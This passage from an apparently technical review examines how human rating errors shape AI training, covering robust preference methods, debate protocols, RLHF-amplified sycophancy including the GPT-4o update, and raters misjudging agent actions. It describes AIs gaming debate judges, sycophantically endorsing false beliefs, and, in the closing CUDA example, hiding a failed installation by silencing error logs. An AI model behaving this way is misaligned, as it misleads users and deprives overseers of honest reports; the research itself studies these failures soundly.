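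Their guarantee describes what happens as the share of flipped labels rises slightly from zero. To extend it to heavy corruption, they assume that the true model assigns every flipped label a probability close to zero. This assumption is reasonable for questions with one obvious answer, but it fails for close calls, where the true model assigns both answers a substantial probability.

The training loss shows what this assumption costs. If s is the model's probability for the recorded label, the loss at γ = 2 is 2s³ − 3s². The loss on a label and the loss on its reverse then always add up to −1. Suppose raters split 60–40 in favour of A, and let s be the model's probability for A. The average loss is

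0.6(2s³ − 3s²) + 0.4(−1 − 2s³ + 3s²) = 0.2(2s³ − 3s²) − 0.4,

which is lowest at s = 1. Uniform random flips leave this minimum where it is, without anyone having to know the flip rate. But the minimum is certainty, whatever the size of the majority.

In tests with randomly flipped labels, Hölder-DPO outperformed ordinary DPO and robust DPO. Fujisawa and colleagues reversed 40% of the labels in OpenAssistant, a set of multilingual conversations, and used GPT-4 to compare the trained models' answers with the preferred responses in the data. An eight-billion-parameter model won 63.1% of comparisons when trained with Hölder-DPO, 58.0% with ordinary DPO and 57.4% with robust DPO. A twelve-billion-parameter model won 64.7%, 60.2% and 59.9%, respectively.

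Unlike most of these methods, Hölder-DPO also estimates the share of bad labels. On film reviews with up to 20% of labels flipped, its estimates were accurate. At a true share of 40%, it estimated 24% with γ = 2, 41% with γ = 6 and 44% with γ = 8, and a developer who didn't know the true share would have had no way to choose among those settings. Most of the labels it flagged had been flipped, though (93% at γ = 2).

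### What each method does to honest disagreement

The next table compares the assumptions. The remaining errors omit constants that differ between the methods, so they show how error depends on the corrupted share but can't be used to rank the methods. The last column gives the share each method would estimate from unlimited, uncorrupted labels if careful raters split 80–20 on every pair. It assumes the developer discards 5% of the labels, sets λ to 0.5 or uses γ = 2, depending on the method.

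| Source | Assumed limit | Remaining error at 5% corruption | Must the developer state the limit? | Estimate for an honest 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues | Every label has the same chance α of being bad | 0.05 | No | 80% |
| Mandal and colleagues | An attacker alters a share α | 0.05, 0.22 or 0.47, depending on coverage | Yes | 84% |
| Ni and Lai | At most F flips in T rounds | 0.05 per round | Yes | 80% |
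| Bukharin and colleagues | Few labels have a shift | 0.22 | No, but λ needs tuning | 87.5% |
| Fujisawa and colleagues | Flipped labels look almost impossible | None, to a first approximation | No, but γ needs setting | 100% |

Methods exaggerate the majority when they use a label's value to decide how much to trust it, because they cannot distinguish the votes of the honest 20% from mistakes. This may do little harm when the aim is to find the better of two programs, but when the aim is to learn how strongly people feel about a disputed question, discarding the dissenters also corrupts the data.

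### Outliers or a slight tilt

All of these limits assume that corruption is in some sense rare. But human error might instead slightly bias most labels, for instance if nearly every rater gives a little extra credit to the longer answer.

Bukharin and colleagues estimated that outliers made up 1.2% of Anthropic's dialogue data, while Fujisawa and colleagues estimated about 25%. The same raters cannot have made errors at both rates, so the figures must largely reflect the methods. Bukharin and colleagues counted labels with a nonzero shift, and that count depends on their choice of λ. Fujisawa and colleagues' method, Hölder-DPO, tends to count honest minority votes as errors. On data where raters often disagree, those votes alone could account for much of the 25%.

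Some of the flagged labels were probably real mistakes. An AI judge agreed less often with the labels R³M flagged than with the others. When Fujisawa and colleagues removed the labels Hölder-DPO flagged, every training method they tried improved, and ordinary DPO on the cleaned data beat Hölder-DPO on the full data. But we would also expect both results if the methods had flagged close calls, which teach a model little and on which any judge would often disagree with the rater.

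These methods would not protect against a tilt, a small bias that affects every label. Suppose raters add 0.2 points of reward to whichever answer is longer. An even split becomes 55–45, and no individual label looks suspicious. Methods that assume sparse shifts no longer guarantee anything, because every label is shifted. Discarding the labels that fit worst increases the bias, because when the split was originally even, those labels are the votes for the shorter answer. Huber's model can accommodate the tilt, but if it has to cover lopsided pairs too, α must be about 18%, which makes the error floor correspondingly high.

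Capping can still help against some frequent errors. In another of Bukharin and colleagues' robot tests, the simulated rater gave too much weight to the end of each clip, which distorts every comparison. R³M raised the performance of HalfCheetah, a running robot, from 69% to 79% of what the true reward achieves, recovering about a third of the loss.

The limited evidence on real raters points to systematic shifts and clusters of errors more than to scattered outliers. In Ghafouri and colleagues' harm ratings, the less consistent raters gave lower scores, and this shift affects half the data. Fujisawa and colleagues examined the dialogue labels that their method had removed and found that many concerned requests an AI should refuse. Both answers often complied, so the raters had no good option and ranked them inconsistently.

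Such clusters are a problem for Huber's model even when the overall share of bad labels is small, because bad labels can make up more than half of the labels on the affected items. When half of an item's labels are bad, a unanimous preference for A and a unanimous preference for B can produce the same data.

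## Debate before a judge who is wrong on a few unknown questions

If most raters misjudge an item, no way of combining their labels recovers the right answer, and the developer has to ask them a different question. Debate is a method for finding a better one, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 for supervising an AI that knows more than its judge. Two AIs argue for opposing answers, a person decides which one won, and training rewards the winner. The method assumes that false claims are harder to defend than to refute, which would make honesty the winning strategy.

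### Narrowing the dispute

A person can't check every step of a long research project, so the AIs narrow the dispute first. One AI, the proponent, splits its claim into sub-claims. The other, the challenger, picks a sub-claim to attack. The proponent then splits that sub-claim, and they repeat the process until they reach a question that a person can answer directly. If every claim has ten sub-claims and the debate goes five levels deep, there are 100,000 possible final questions, and the person answers only one. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, compare this to a game of Go between strong players, which follows only one line of play but is still evidence of which moves were best.

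A dishonest proponent can exploit debate by making an argument so complicated that neither AI can find its flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a version in which the challenger estimates how likely each sub-claim is to be true. This version works for stable arguments, whose conclusions don't change when these probabilities change slightly.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, explain the value of stability with a claim that is true if most published papers on a subject support it. Suppose the proponent says two thirds of the papers support the claim. If the claim is false, at most half of them do, so the proponent is lying about at least one sixth of all the papers. A challenger who picks one of the supposedly supportive papers at random finds a lie with probability at least (1/6)/(2/3), or one in four. Sixteen such picks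 would miss every lie at most about 1% of the time.

If the proponent says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single lie about one paper is enough to make that statement false, and the challenger may have to check all 50 to find it. Under Li and colleagues' rules, the proponent loses if the challenger shows that the proponent's argument is this sensitive to a single lie.

Robust arguments also tolerate more human error. With 66 supportive papers out of 99, people would have to misjudge 17 of them to overturn the majority. With 50, one misjudgement would be enough. But Li and colleagues assume the person's answers are correct. They guarantee that the challenger can lead the person to a false sub-claim, but not that the person will recognise it as false.

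### The overwriting rule

Asking people the same question repeatedly averages out random errors but not systematic ones. In 2025, Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute proposed a debate rule to handle systematic errors. They assume that people are wrong, perhaps every time, on at most a fraction δ of questions, and that nobody knows which ones.

Let μ be the distribution of questions on which δ is measured. The challenger chooses a function R that marks some questions for overwriting, subject to

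P(R(x) = 1) ≤ δ for a question x drawn from μ.

Whenever the person answers a marked question, the challenger may replace the answer with any other. Hilton and Irving state that if both AIs have unlimited computing power, then in equilibrium the proponent wins exactly when it has an argument that still holds whichever δ of the questions the person gets wrong.

This protects against human error. Suppose a claim is false and the proponent wins only because people answer some questions wrongly. Those questions make up at most δ of the total, so the challenger can mark exactly those questions and correct the answers. The debate then runs on correct answers, and the proponent loses. This requires the challenger, but not the developer, to know where the errors are.

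Some true claims lose too. The challenger can overwrite correct answers on up to δ of the questions, and people may be wrong on another δ. A true claim is therefore certain to win only if it would still have enough support after wrong answers on up to 2δ of the questions. Suppose that the 99 papers are the only questions, that people judge them all correctly and that δ is 10%. The challenger can overwrite nine answers, which reduces 66 supportive papers to 57, still a majority. A true claim with 50 supportive papers would drop to 41 and lose.

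### Representing the rule

The function R must assign a verdict to every possible question. Even for questions only 100 bits long, that means more than 10³⁰ verdicts, so the challenger cannot write them all out at the start of the debate.

Hilton and Irving suggest that the developer instead save a snapshot of the challenger after it has seen the main question. To find out whether R marks a particular question, the developer asks the snapshot, then resets it so that earlier questions cannot influence later answers. To check that the snapshot doesn't mark too many questions, the developer draws a sample from μ and counts how many it marks. If the true rate is 1%, a sample of 10,000 questions measures it to within about 0.2 percentage points. This check measures only how often the challenger overwrites answers and gives no information about how often people are wrong.

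The snapshot must also work out in advance which answers it will change anywhere in the debate, which could be very hard. The challenger could instead decide as the debate proceeds, but different branches of the argument may lead to the same questions, so there is no simple way to divide the allowance of δ between branches. Hilton and Irving leave this problem unsolved. They also note that a challenger with limited computing power can mark only sets of questions that it can describe efficiently. If people's errors follow no pattern that the challenger can find, the rule may not correct them.

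Snapshots are hard to test when people play the debaters, because nobody can save and restore a person's state of mind. UK AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* raises this problem for cross-examination, an earlier technique that uses snapshots to catch debaters who exploit ambiguous language. The agenda also calls for a first test of prover-estimator debate with human participants.

### When debaters choose the questions

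The main weakness of the proposal is that δ depends on the distribution of questions. People might be wrong on 1% of the questions they ordinarily encounter, but trained debaters ask different questions. Training rewards a dishonest debater whenever the person makes a mistake in its favour, so the debater may learn to steer debates towards questions that people get wrong.

A limit on how much the distribution changes gives a limit on the error rate. Let E be the set of questions that people get wrong, μ(x) the ordinary frequency of question x and ν(x) its frequency in debates. If no question becomes more than k times as frequent, then ν(x) ≤ k·μ(x) for every x. Adding up over the questions in E gives

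ν(E) ≤ k·μ(E) ≤ k·δ.

With δ = 1% and k = 50, the person could be wrong on 50% of the questions that debates reach. On questions with two answers, that is no better than tossing a coin. To keep the error rate below 5% at k = 50, δ would have to be below 0.1%.

Large values of k are easy to reach. Suppose that questions about an obscure statistical method make up one in 10,000 ordinary questions and one in 100 debate questions. Then k is at least 100, and if δ = 1%, the bound k·δ is at least 100%, which doesn't rule out the person being wrong every time. The actual error rate could be much lower, since it reaches k·δ only if all the questions the person gets wrong become k times as common. If debaters concentrate on certain subjects for reasons unrelated to the person's errors, the rate might not rise at all.

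There are reasons to expect something closer to the bad case. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that optimising AI research for human approval concentrates its errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), by a team at Google DeepMind, shows a similar effect with an AI judge, using mathematics problems with known answers. Without an opponent, the trained AI learned tricks such as impersonation and announcing that the judge was convinced. Adding an opponent reduced this behaviour, but the judge's verdicts still became less reliable as training went on, although an extra rebuttal allowed a weakened judge to come close to the accuracy of the standard one.

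A developer could avoid the factor k by measuring δ directly on debate questions. Hilton and Irving point out that the developer can observe which questions the trained debaters ask, while the ordinary distribution may be unknown. But the developer would still need correct answers to the debate questions, and would have to repeat the measurement whenever further training changed the debaters' behaviour.

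### Choosing δ

In the public discussion of the proposal, one commenter asked how anyone could set δ by experiment when many of the important questions have no known answers. A reply suggested that teams with more time and expertise could sometimes produce more accurate answers, which would give a partial check on ordinary judges if μ were known. This works only where the extra effort removes the error. If the experts share the judges' misconception, δ will look smaller than it is.

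Another suggestion was for the developer to raise δ until the AI stopped making progress on useful tasks, then lower it a little. This makes the debate as strict as is practical, but the reply described it as not ideal. If the highest practical δ is 0.5%, the debate gives no assurance when people are wrong on 2% of questions.

The commenter also doubted that narrow claims could ever win. Suppose the debate is about whether one program will eventually stop, and μ covers questions about all programs. The questions relevant to this program are a tiny fraction of the total, so the challenger can overwrite all of their answers. The proponent then wins only if it can prove its case without relying on the judge.

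This objection seems right when μ is broad. If μ covers a million equally likely questions and δ is 1%, the challenger can overwrite 10,000 answers, more than enough to reject all 99 papers in the earlier example. The developer could instead measure δ over the questions relevant to each debate. One per cent of 99 is less than one paper, so the claim with 66 supportive papers would survive. But people would then have to be right on 99% of the questions in every debate, and one misconception about a subject could make them wrong on most of the questions in a debate about it. A broad μ makes the assumption more believable but lets the challenger defeat nearly any narrow claim.

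### Human error in the debate safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI that does research inside an AI company. They want to show that debate training keeps the share of wrong outputs low and that occasional errors cannot cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

The argument by Buhl and colleagues requires a limit only on the judges' systematic error, because they expect random errors to cancel out during training. The judge in training is an AI that simulates human judgement, so they need to limit both how far people's judgements depart from the truth and how far the simulation departs from people's judgements.

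Buhl and colleagues propose running trial debates to gather evidence about human judges. In mathematics, researchers could compare the judges' verdicts with known answers, but accuracy there may not carry over to subjects where answers are harder to check. In those subjects, researchers could look for known biases but might miss unknown ones. Even if researchers could measure systematic error well, they would still need to decide how much is acceptable, which Buhl and colleagues list as an unresolved problem.

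Buhl and colleagues reduce the demands on judges by excluding questions that involve value judgements, and suggest that debaters might block certain types of claims that people are likely to get systematically wrong. Blocking addresses weaknesses that have already been identified, while the overwriting rule is meant to address the rest. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case to secure.

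### Experiments with human judges

Recent experiments have tested people on whole debates or on an AI's answers, not on the narrow questions at the end of a recursive debate. We therefore cannot get a value for δ from them, but they show which errors persist when judges get help.

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) studied judges who knew that an AI was usually right but not always. In one experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The AI's answers were right 75% of the time. People were right 55% of the time before they talked to the AI and 71% afterwards, so they would have done better by always accepting its answers. Half of them also read the AI's arguments for both options, much like a one-round debate. This made no significant difference to overall accuracy, but in an exploratory analysis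 it helped on questions the AI got wrong.

In the other experiment, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each one, they read GPT-4's answer, which was again right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Recchia and colleagues gave half of the freelancers AI-written suggestions about what to look up. Accuracy was 73% with the suggestions and 74% without. Ten people who researched the questions without seeing any AI answer also scored 73%.

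The online research made participants more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong, including in a group that earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Extra time is therefore an unreliable way to check δ if the judges already know the AI's answer, because the research can strengthen the errors the developer is trying to find. Recchia and colleagues caution that they tested only simple forms of assistance, and that their results provide little evidence about the prospects for better ones.

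*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports more encouraging results from actual debates. The study recruited 507 people to judge claims about little-known developments in science and technology. About half of them started with a false general belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing claims in three short turns each. Among people who read a debate and then answered the question it was about, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among those who instead questioned a single AI arguing for an assigned answer, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

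The rise after debate was statistically significant, but judges still chose the wrong answer 42% of the time. The percentages imply a group of 92 people, too few to show that their final accuracy of 57.6% is better than chance. Part of the gain could also come from an unluckily low first score, since people who guess twice will tend to score closer to 50% the second time.

Combining judges' verdicts helped more. When Carro and colleagues pooled verdicts in small groups and weighted them by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Voting cannot correct a mistake that every judge makes, so some of the errors must have differed between judges. Letting judges discuss the debate before giving a final answer did not help further.

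In this study, the researchers assigned the claims that the AIs argued for. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the results therefore describe average performance, not performance against an opponent that searches for the claims people are most likely to misjudge. The study did not test what happens as k in the bound grows.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) came closer to an adversarial test. The researchers had 369 people read AI debates about detective stories and choose between the real culprit and an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side presented its case in a style designed to exploit a bias in human judgement. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers used such styles for both truthful and false cases. They kept only debates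 in which the change of style had swayed at least one AI judge, so an arbitrary change would probably have less effect.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this gap to speaking order. However, they used only four stories and kept the order fixed within each, so the gap may be partly because the two stories where the truthful side spoke first were easier.

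Judges who based their explanations on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. A protocol that directed all judges to such evidence might improve accuracy, but the gap may exist because people who reason well are more likely to mention physical evidence.

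## Raters who reward agreement

Sycophancy has several meanings in AI research, but here it means endorsing a user's false belief. A user might ask whether muscle turns into fat without exercise, and add that they think it does. The AI can agree, or it can explain that this is a myth. If most raters prefer the answer that agrees, perhaps because it seems kinder or because they share the misconception, they make the same error on the same items. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) traces this preference from the labels to the reward model, and then to the trained AI.

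### From the raters' lean to a reward gap

Take one prompt that signals a false belief, and sort the possible responses into those that agree with the user and those that correct the user. For any pair with one response of each kind, let P be the probability that a rater prefers the agreeing one. Shapira and colleagues define the raters' bias on that prompt as

B = average of log[P/(1 − P)],

where the average covers all such mixed pairs, weighted by how often the untrained AI would produce them. If P is 62% for every pair, B is 0.5.

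The Bradley–Terry model treats the log-odds that a rater prefers one response to another as the difference between their rewards. So if the model describes the raters exactly and data are unlimited, the average reward is exactly B higher for agreeing responses than for correcting ones.

B averages log-odds, not votes, so a few responses that lose heavily can outweigh many that win narrowly. Suppose 90% of agreeing responses win 60% of their comparisons against corrections, while the other 10% are so servile that they win only 1%. Agreeing responses then win 54% of comparisons overall, but B is −0.09, so the reward model scores them slightly lower than corrections on average.

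If the Bradley–Terry model doesn't fit the raters, B can be positive while the reward gap is negative. Shapira and colleagues prove that this cannot happen when B is large compared with the model's error. For example, if all real and predicted probabilities for mixed pairs lie between 10% and 90%, and the predictions are off by two percentage points on average, any B above about 0.22 guarantees a reward gap in favour of agreement.

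### The covariance theorem

Training then has the same objective as DPO. The ideal solution multiplies each response's starting probability by w = e^(s·reward), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Here s is the optimisation strength, equal to 1/β, where β is the penalty for straying from the starting model.

Let g be any measurable behaviour, such as a score of 1 for responses that agree with a false belief and 0 for the rest. After training, its average is avg(g·w)/avg(w), where both averages are over the starting model's responses. Subtracting the starting average gives

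change in g = [avg(g·w) − avg(g)·avg(w)]/avg(w) = Cov(g, w)/avg(w).

Since avg(w) is positive, training makes a behaviour more common exactly when the behaviour covaries positively with the exponentiated reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the same identity, which evolutionary biologists call the Price equation, to each training step and adds up the changes.

Suppose the starting model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and that the reward is 0.5 for agreeing answers and 0 for correcting ones. At strength 2, the weight w is e for agreeing answers and 1 for correcting ones. This multiplies the odds of agreement by e, from 0.43 to 1.16, so the AI agrees 54% of the time. The theorem gives the same increase of 24 percentage points, which is the covariance, 0.3 × 0.7 × (e − 1) = 0.36, divided by the average weight, 1.52.

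| Optimisation strength | Odds of agreement multiplied by | Share of answers that agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30% |
| 1 | 1.6 | 41% |
| 2 | 2.7 | 54% |
| 4 | 7.4 | 76% |
| 8 | 55 | 96% |

In every row, the raters prefer the agreeing answer 62% of the time. At strength 8, the AI trained on their labels agrees 96% of the time. An AI that rarely agreed before training changes much less. If it agreed 1% of the time, strength 2 raises that to only 2.7%.

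When rewards vary among agreeing answers or among corrections, the difference between the two groups' average rewards predicts whether agreement will rise or fall only under weak optimisation. Suppose every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, while 90% of corrections have a reward of 0 and the other 10% are excellent and have a reward of 2. Agreeing answers have the higher average reward, and their share rises from 30% to 42% at optimisation strength 1. At strength 3, optimisation favours the excellent corrections so strongly that the share of agreeing answers falls to 17%. A few agreeing answers with very high rewards could likewise outweigh a higher average reward for corrections.

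### Best-of-N selection

A developer can also use a reward model without further training, by sampling N responses and keeping the one with the highest reward. Let U be a response's reward quantile, meaning the probability that a fresh response from the same model scores no higher. A response wins if all N − 1 competitors score below it, which has probability U^(N−1). Shapira and colleagues show that

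change in g = N · Cov(g, U^(N−1)).

This formula describes the sampling procedure exactly, apart from ties, whereas the earlier theorem assumes that training reaches its ideal solution.

Best-of-N depends only on the ranking of responses, so even a tiny bias toward agreement can have a large effect if it is consistent. Suppose again that 30% of answers agree, and that every one scores above every correction. The selected answer then agrees unless all N samples are corrections, which happens with probability 0.7^N. Agreement rises to 51% for N = 2, 76% for N = 4 and 94% for N = 8, whether the reward gap is 0.5 or 0.001. In practice, the two kinds of answer overlap in reward, which weakens the effect.

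### Random flips and larger panels

Suppose instead that careful raters prefer the correction 62% of the time. Training at strength 2 then lowers agreement from 30% to 14%. If a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, the recorded preference for the correction drops to 56% and the reward gap halves, but training still lowers agreement to 21%. When each kind of answer has a single reward, flipping labels at a uniform rate below one half doesn't change which kind gets the higher reward. A bias towards agreement that raters share does change it once agreement wins more than half of the votes.

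Averages over varied answers are less robust, because random flips shrink lopsided preferences the most. In the servile-response example, flipping a quarter of the labels would move B from −0.09 to 0.07. A developer who knows the flip rate can correct for this, but the same correction would only strengthen a bias the raters share.

Adding raters with the same bias toward agreement makes the estimate of their 0.5 reward gap more precise but doesn't reduce the gap, and majority voting widens it. If each rater independently has a 62% chance of preferring the agreeing answer, a panel of eleven prefers it about 80% of the time. A reward model trained on the panel's verdicts learns a gap of 1.4, and training at strength 2 then raises agreement to 87%, compared with 54% for a gap of 0.5.

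*Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives a formula for panels whose members' biases are correlated. If the correlation is ρ, averaging k members reduces bias as much as averaging k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent ones. Twelve members with ρ = 0.9 therefore reduce bias only as much as 1.1 independent members would. Averaging still cuts random noise to 29% of one member's, so the panel's average looks precise but is almost as biased as a single member.

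Replacing people with several AI judges has the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine AI judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of roughly 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

### How often reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested three public reward models rather than raters. The models had 0.4 billion to seven billion parameters and were trained on human comparisons. The prompts were factual questions from an existing sycophancy benchmark, with added pressure from the user. In some prompts, the user suggested an answer but admitted to being unsure. In others, the AI had already answered, and the user objected and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses when instructed to support the user's view and 64 when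 instructed to put accuracy first. The reward models then scored the responses.

Agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer and similar for all three reward models.

Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that some of this may reflect a preference for the encouraging style that the first set of instructions produces. In one of their prompt templates, the user also suggests the correct answer, so rewarding agreement there would be appropriate.

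They then divided the prompts by the sign of the reward gap and applied best-of-N to a separate Llama model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. But the same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the answers, so the test mainly confirms that the gap carries over to another model's responses. The Llama model was also more sycophantic across all prompts after reinforcement learning than before. Counting prompts would not have predicted this, since most of the gaps favoured correction.

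### How far real raters lean

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's dialogue data for 23 features, then used the labels to predict which response the rater had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But no feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and raters also rewarded truthfulness.

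In a separate test with 266 misconceptions, Sharma and colleagues paired persuasive answers that endorsed a misconception with answers that corrected and explained it, then asked five crowdworkers to choose from each pair. The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognise. They had not written the prompts and could not look anything up.

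In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to separate agreement with sound claims from agreement with unsound ones. The table shows, in percentage points, how often raters preferred the more agreeable response minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one. Chatbot Arena collects votes from users of an open website, and Community Alignment recruits raters in five countries.

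| Claims by the user | Anthropic's dialogues | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Excluding ties, raters chose the more agreeable response 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. This overall preference for agreement is smaller than in the worked example, and much of it is justified because the user was right. But on invalid moral claims, Chatbot Arena voters strongly favored agreement, while Community Alignment raters slightly disfavored it. The direction of the bias depends on the raters and what they are asked to judge, so a developer cannot infer it from another dataset.

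Models can also become sycophantic before preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy in three families of open models on three benchmarks after each stage of training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Most of the sycophancy was already present after the models had learned to imitate example answers. However, other AI systems that had been through preference training wrote many of those examples, so some of this sycophancy may still come indirectly from raters.

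When Sharma and colleagues applied best-of-N sampling with the preference model behind Anthropic's Claude 2, two forms of sycophancy declined. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, biased feedback on users' work and repetition of users' mistakes both increased. The covariance theorem is consistent with both results, because it allows training to increase or decrease sycophancy.

### The GPT-4o update

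On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

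The GPT‑4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

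Giving user ratings more weight in a combined reward can make a model more sycophantic. Suppose agreeing with the user scores 0.4 lower than correcting them on the main signal, but 0.6 higher on user ratings. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings have the rest, agreement scores 0.2 lower overall. With equal weights, it scores 0.1 higher, so further optimisation increases sycophancy.

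OpenAI did not catch the problem in its checks before release. The automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because users liked the update. Their approval was weak evidence, because it came from the same kind of judgement as the thumbs-up ratings and would share their bias.

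ChatGPT users who rate replies are rating answers to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes reward models more sycophantic than using independent raters does, because people tend to favour answers that match their beliefs. The GPT-4o episode fits the conjecture but doesn't test it, because OpenAI changed several things at once and didn't publish measurements of their separate effects.

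### An agreement penalty

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting an amount λ from the reward of every response that endorses a false belief. Let m₁ be the average of e^(s·reward) over the starting model's agreeing responses, and m₀ the same average over its corrections. If m₁ is larger, the penalty is

λ = (1/s) · log(m₁/m₀),

and otherwise it is zero. In the worked example at strength 2, m₁/m₀ is e and λ is 0.5, which exactly cancels the reward advantage and keeps agreement at 30%. Of all the AIs that agree with the false belief no more often than the starting model, this penalty yields the one closest to the result of ordinary training. It prevents training from adding sycophancy but leaves the original 30% in place.

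The developer doesn't need to know why raters favour agreement, because politeness, a shared misconception and fatigue would all require the same penalty if they produced the same rewards. But the developer must know the direction of the error and measure it. That requires detecting agreement in each response and identifying prompts that contain a false belief, which amounts to checking the facts in users' messages. A separate λ for each prompt would also be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single value that prevents an increase on average.

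An imperfect detector may work well until optimisation becomes strong. Suppose it misses one agreeing answer in six, perhaps because those answers endorse the belief only by implication. With λ = 0.5, agreement in the worked example rises from 30% to 36% at strength 2. At strength 8 it reaches 81%, and the detector misses nearly all of the agreeing answers.

Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty, but Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, had already tried a similar one. They trained a simple classifier to recognise sycophancy from a reward model's internal activity, and subtracted its score from the reward. They then asked a language model for feedback on 300 poems, sometimes adding that the user liked or disliked the poem, and chose the response with the highest reward from up to 32. As the number of responses grew, the user's opinion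 influenced the chosen feedback more under the ordinary reward and less under the penalised one.

### When the user is right

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) defines agreement as sycophantic when the user's claim is false and genuine when it is true. The wording can be the same in both cases, so a penalty on all agreement would also punish the AI for confirming correct answers. For many other claims, such as those about a person's tastes, faith or experiences, there may be nothing to correct.

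Accurate labels can also teach an AI to agree too much. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes models trained on arithmetic problems in which the user always gives the right answer and the AI confirms it. The models learned to confirm wrong answers as well. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that preference data with many valid claims could have a similar effect, even if the raters judged every item correctly. So finding no bias on the false claims in a dataset doesn't guarantee that the trained AI will correct false claims.

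Training an AI to stand its ground can also make it less willing to correct its mistakes. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured how often models gave up a correct answer under pressure alone, and how often they corrected a wrong answer when shown evidence. On a fact-checking dataset, training an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to resist pressure made it 33 percentage points less likely to give up a correct answer, but also about 50 points less likely to correct a wrong one. Training the model on both skills together made it 26 points less likely to give up a correct answer on that dataset, and no less likely to correct a wrong one. On a set of mathematics problems, however, the same joint training made the model 11 points more likely to give up a correct answer.

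## Raters who misjudge what the AI did

In an early experiment with human feedback, raters watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes gave credit for a grasp when the hand was only in front of the ball. They wanted the right behaviour but misjudged what had happened. People who rate AI agents face the same problem when the agent runs commands or reads web pages they never see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) cites the robot hand as an early case and works out what training on such ratings produces.

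In their model, a rater sees an observation o, such as a log file, and forms a belief B(s | o) about which full history s produced it. If G(s) is the history's true value to the rater, the rater judges the observation by

G_obs(o) = Σ B(s | o) · G(s),

the average value of the histories that might lie behind it. The rater then chooses between two observations as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, but with these averages in place of the true values. A developer who assumes that the rater saw everything will learn G_obs, so training rewards the AI for how good its work looks. DPO has the same problem.

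### Hiding a failed installation

In one example, an AI installs graphics drivers, worth 1 point, and can then try to install a package called CUDA. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The rater sees only the log, so the AI can hide a failure by switching off error messages, though hiding it subtracts 1 more point.

If the log shows only the drivers, the AI may have stopped there, for a total of 1, or hidden a failure, for a total of −5. A rater who thinks these equally likely values the log at −2. A visible failure has a total of −4, so the rater scores the hidden failure higher even though it is worse.

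Suppose half of all attempts succeed. Installing with error messages on is worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5, and the rater values it correctly. Hiding errors is worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3.0, but the rater values it at 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5, so training favours hiding them. For training to favour leaving them on, the rater would have to be more than 83% sure that a silent log conceals a failure.

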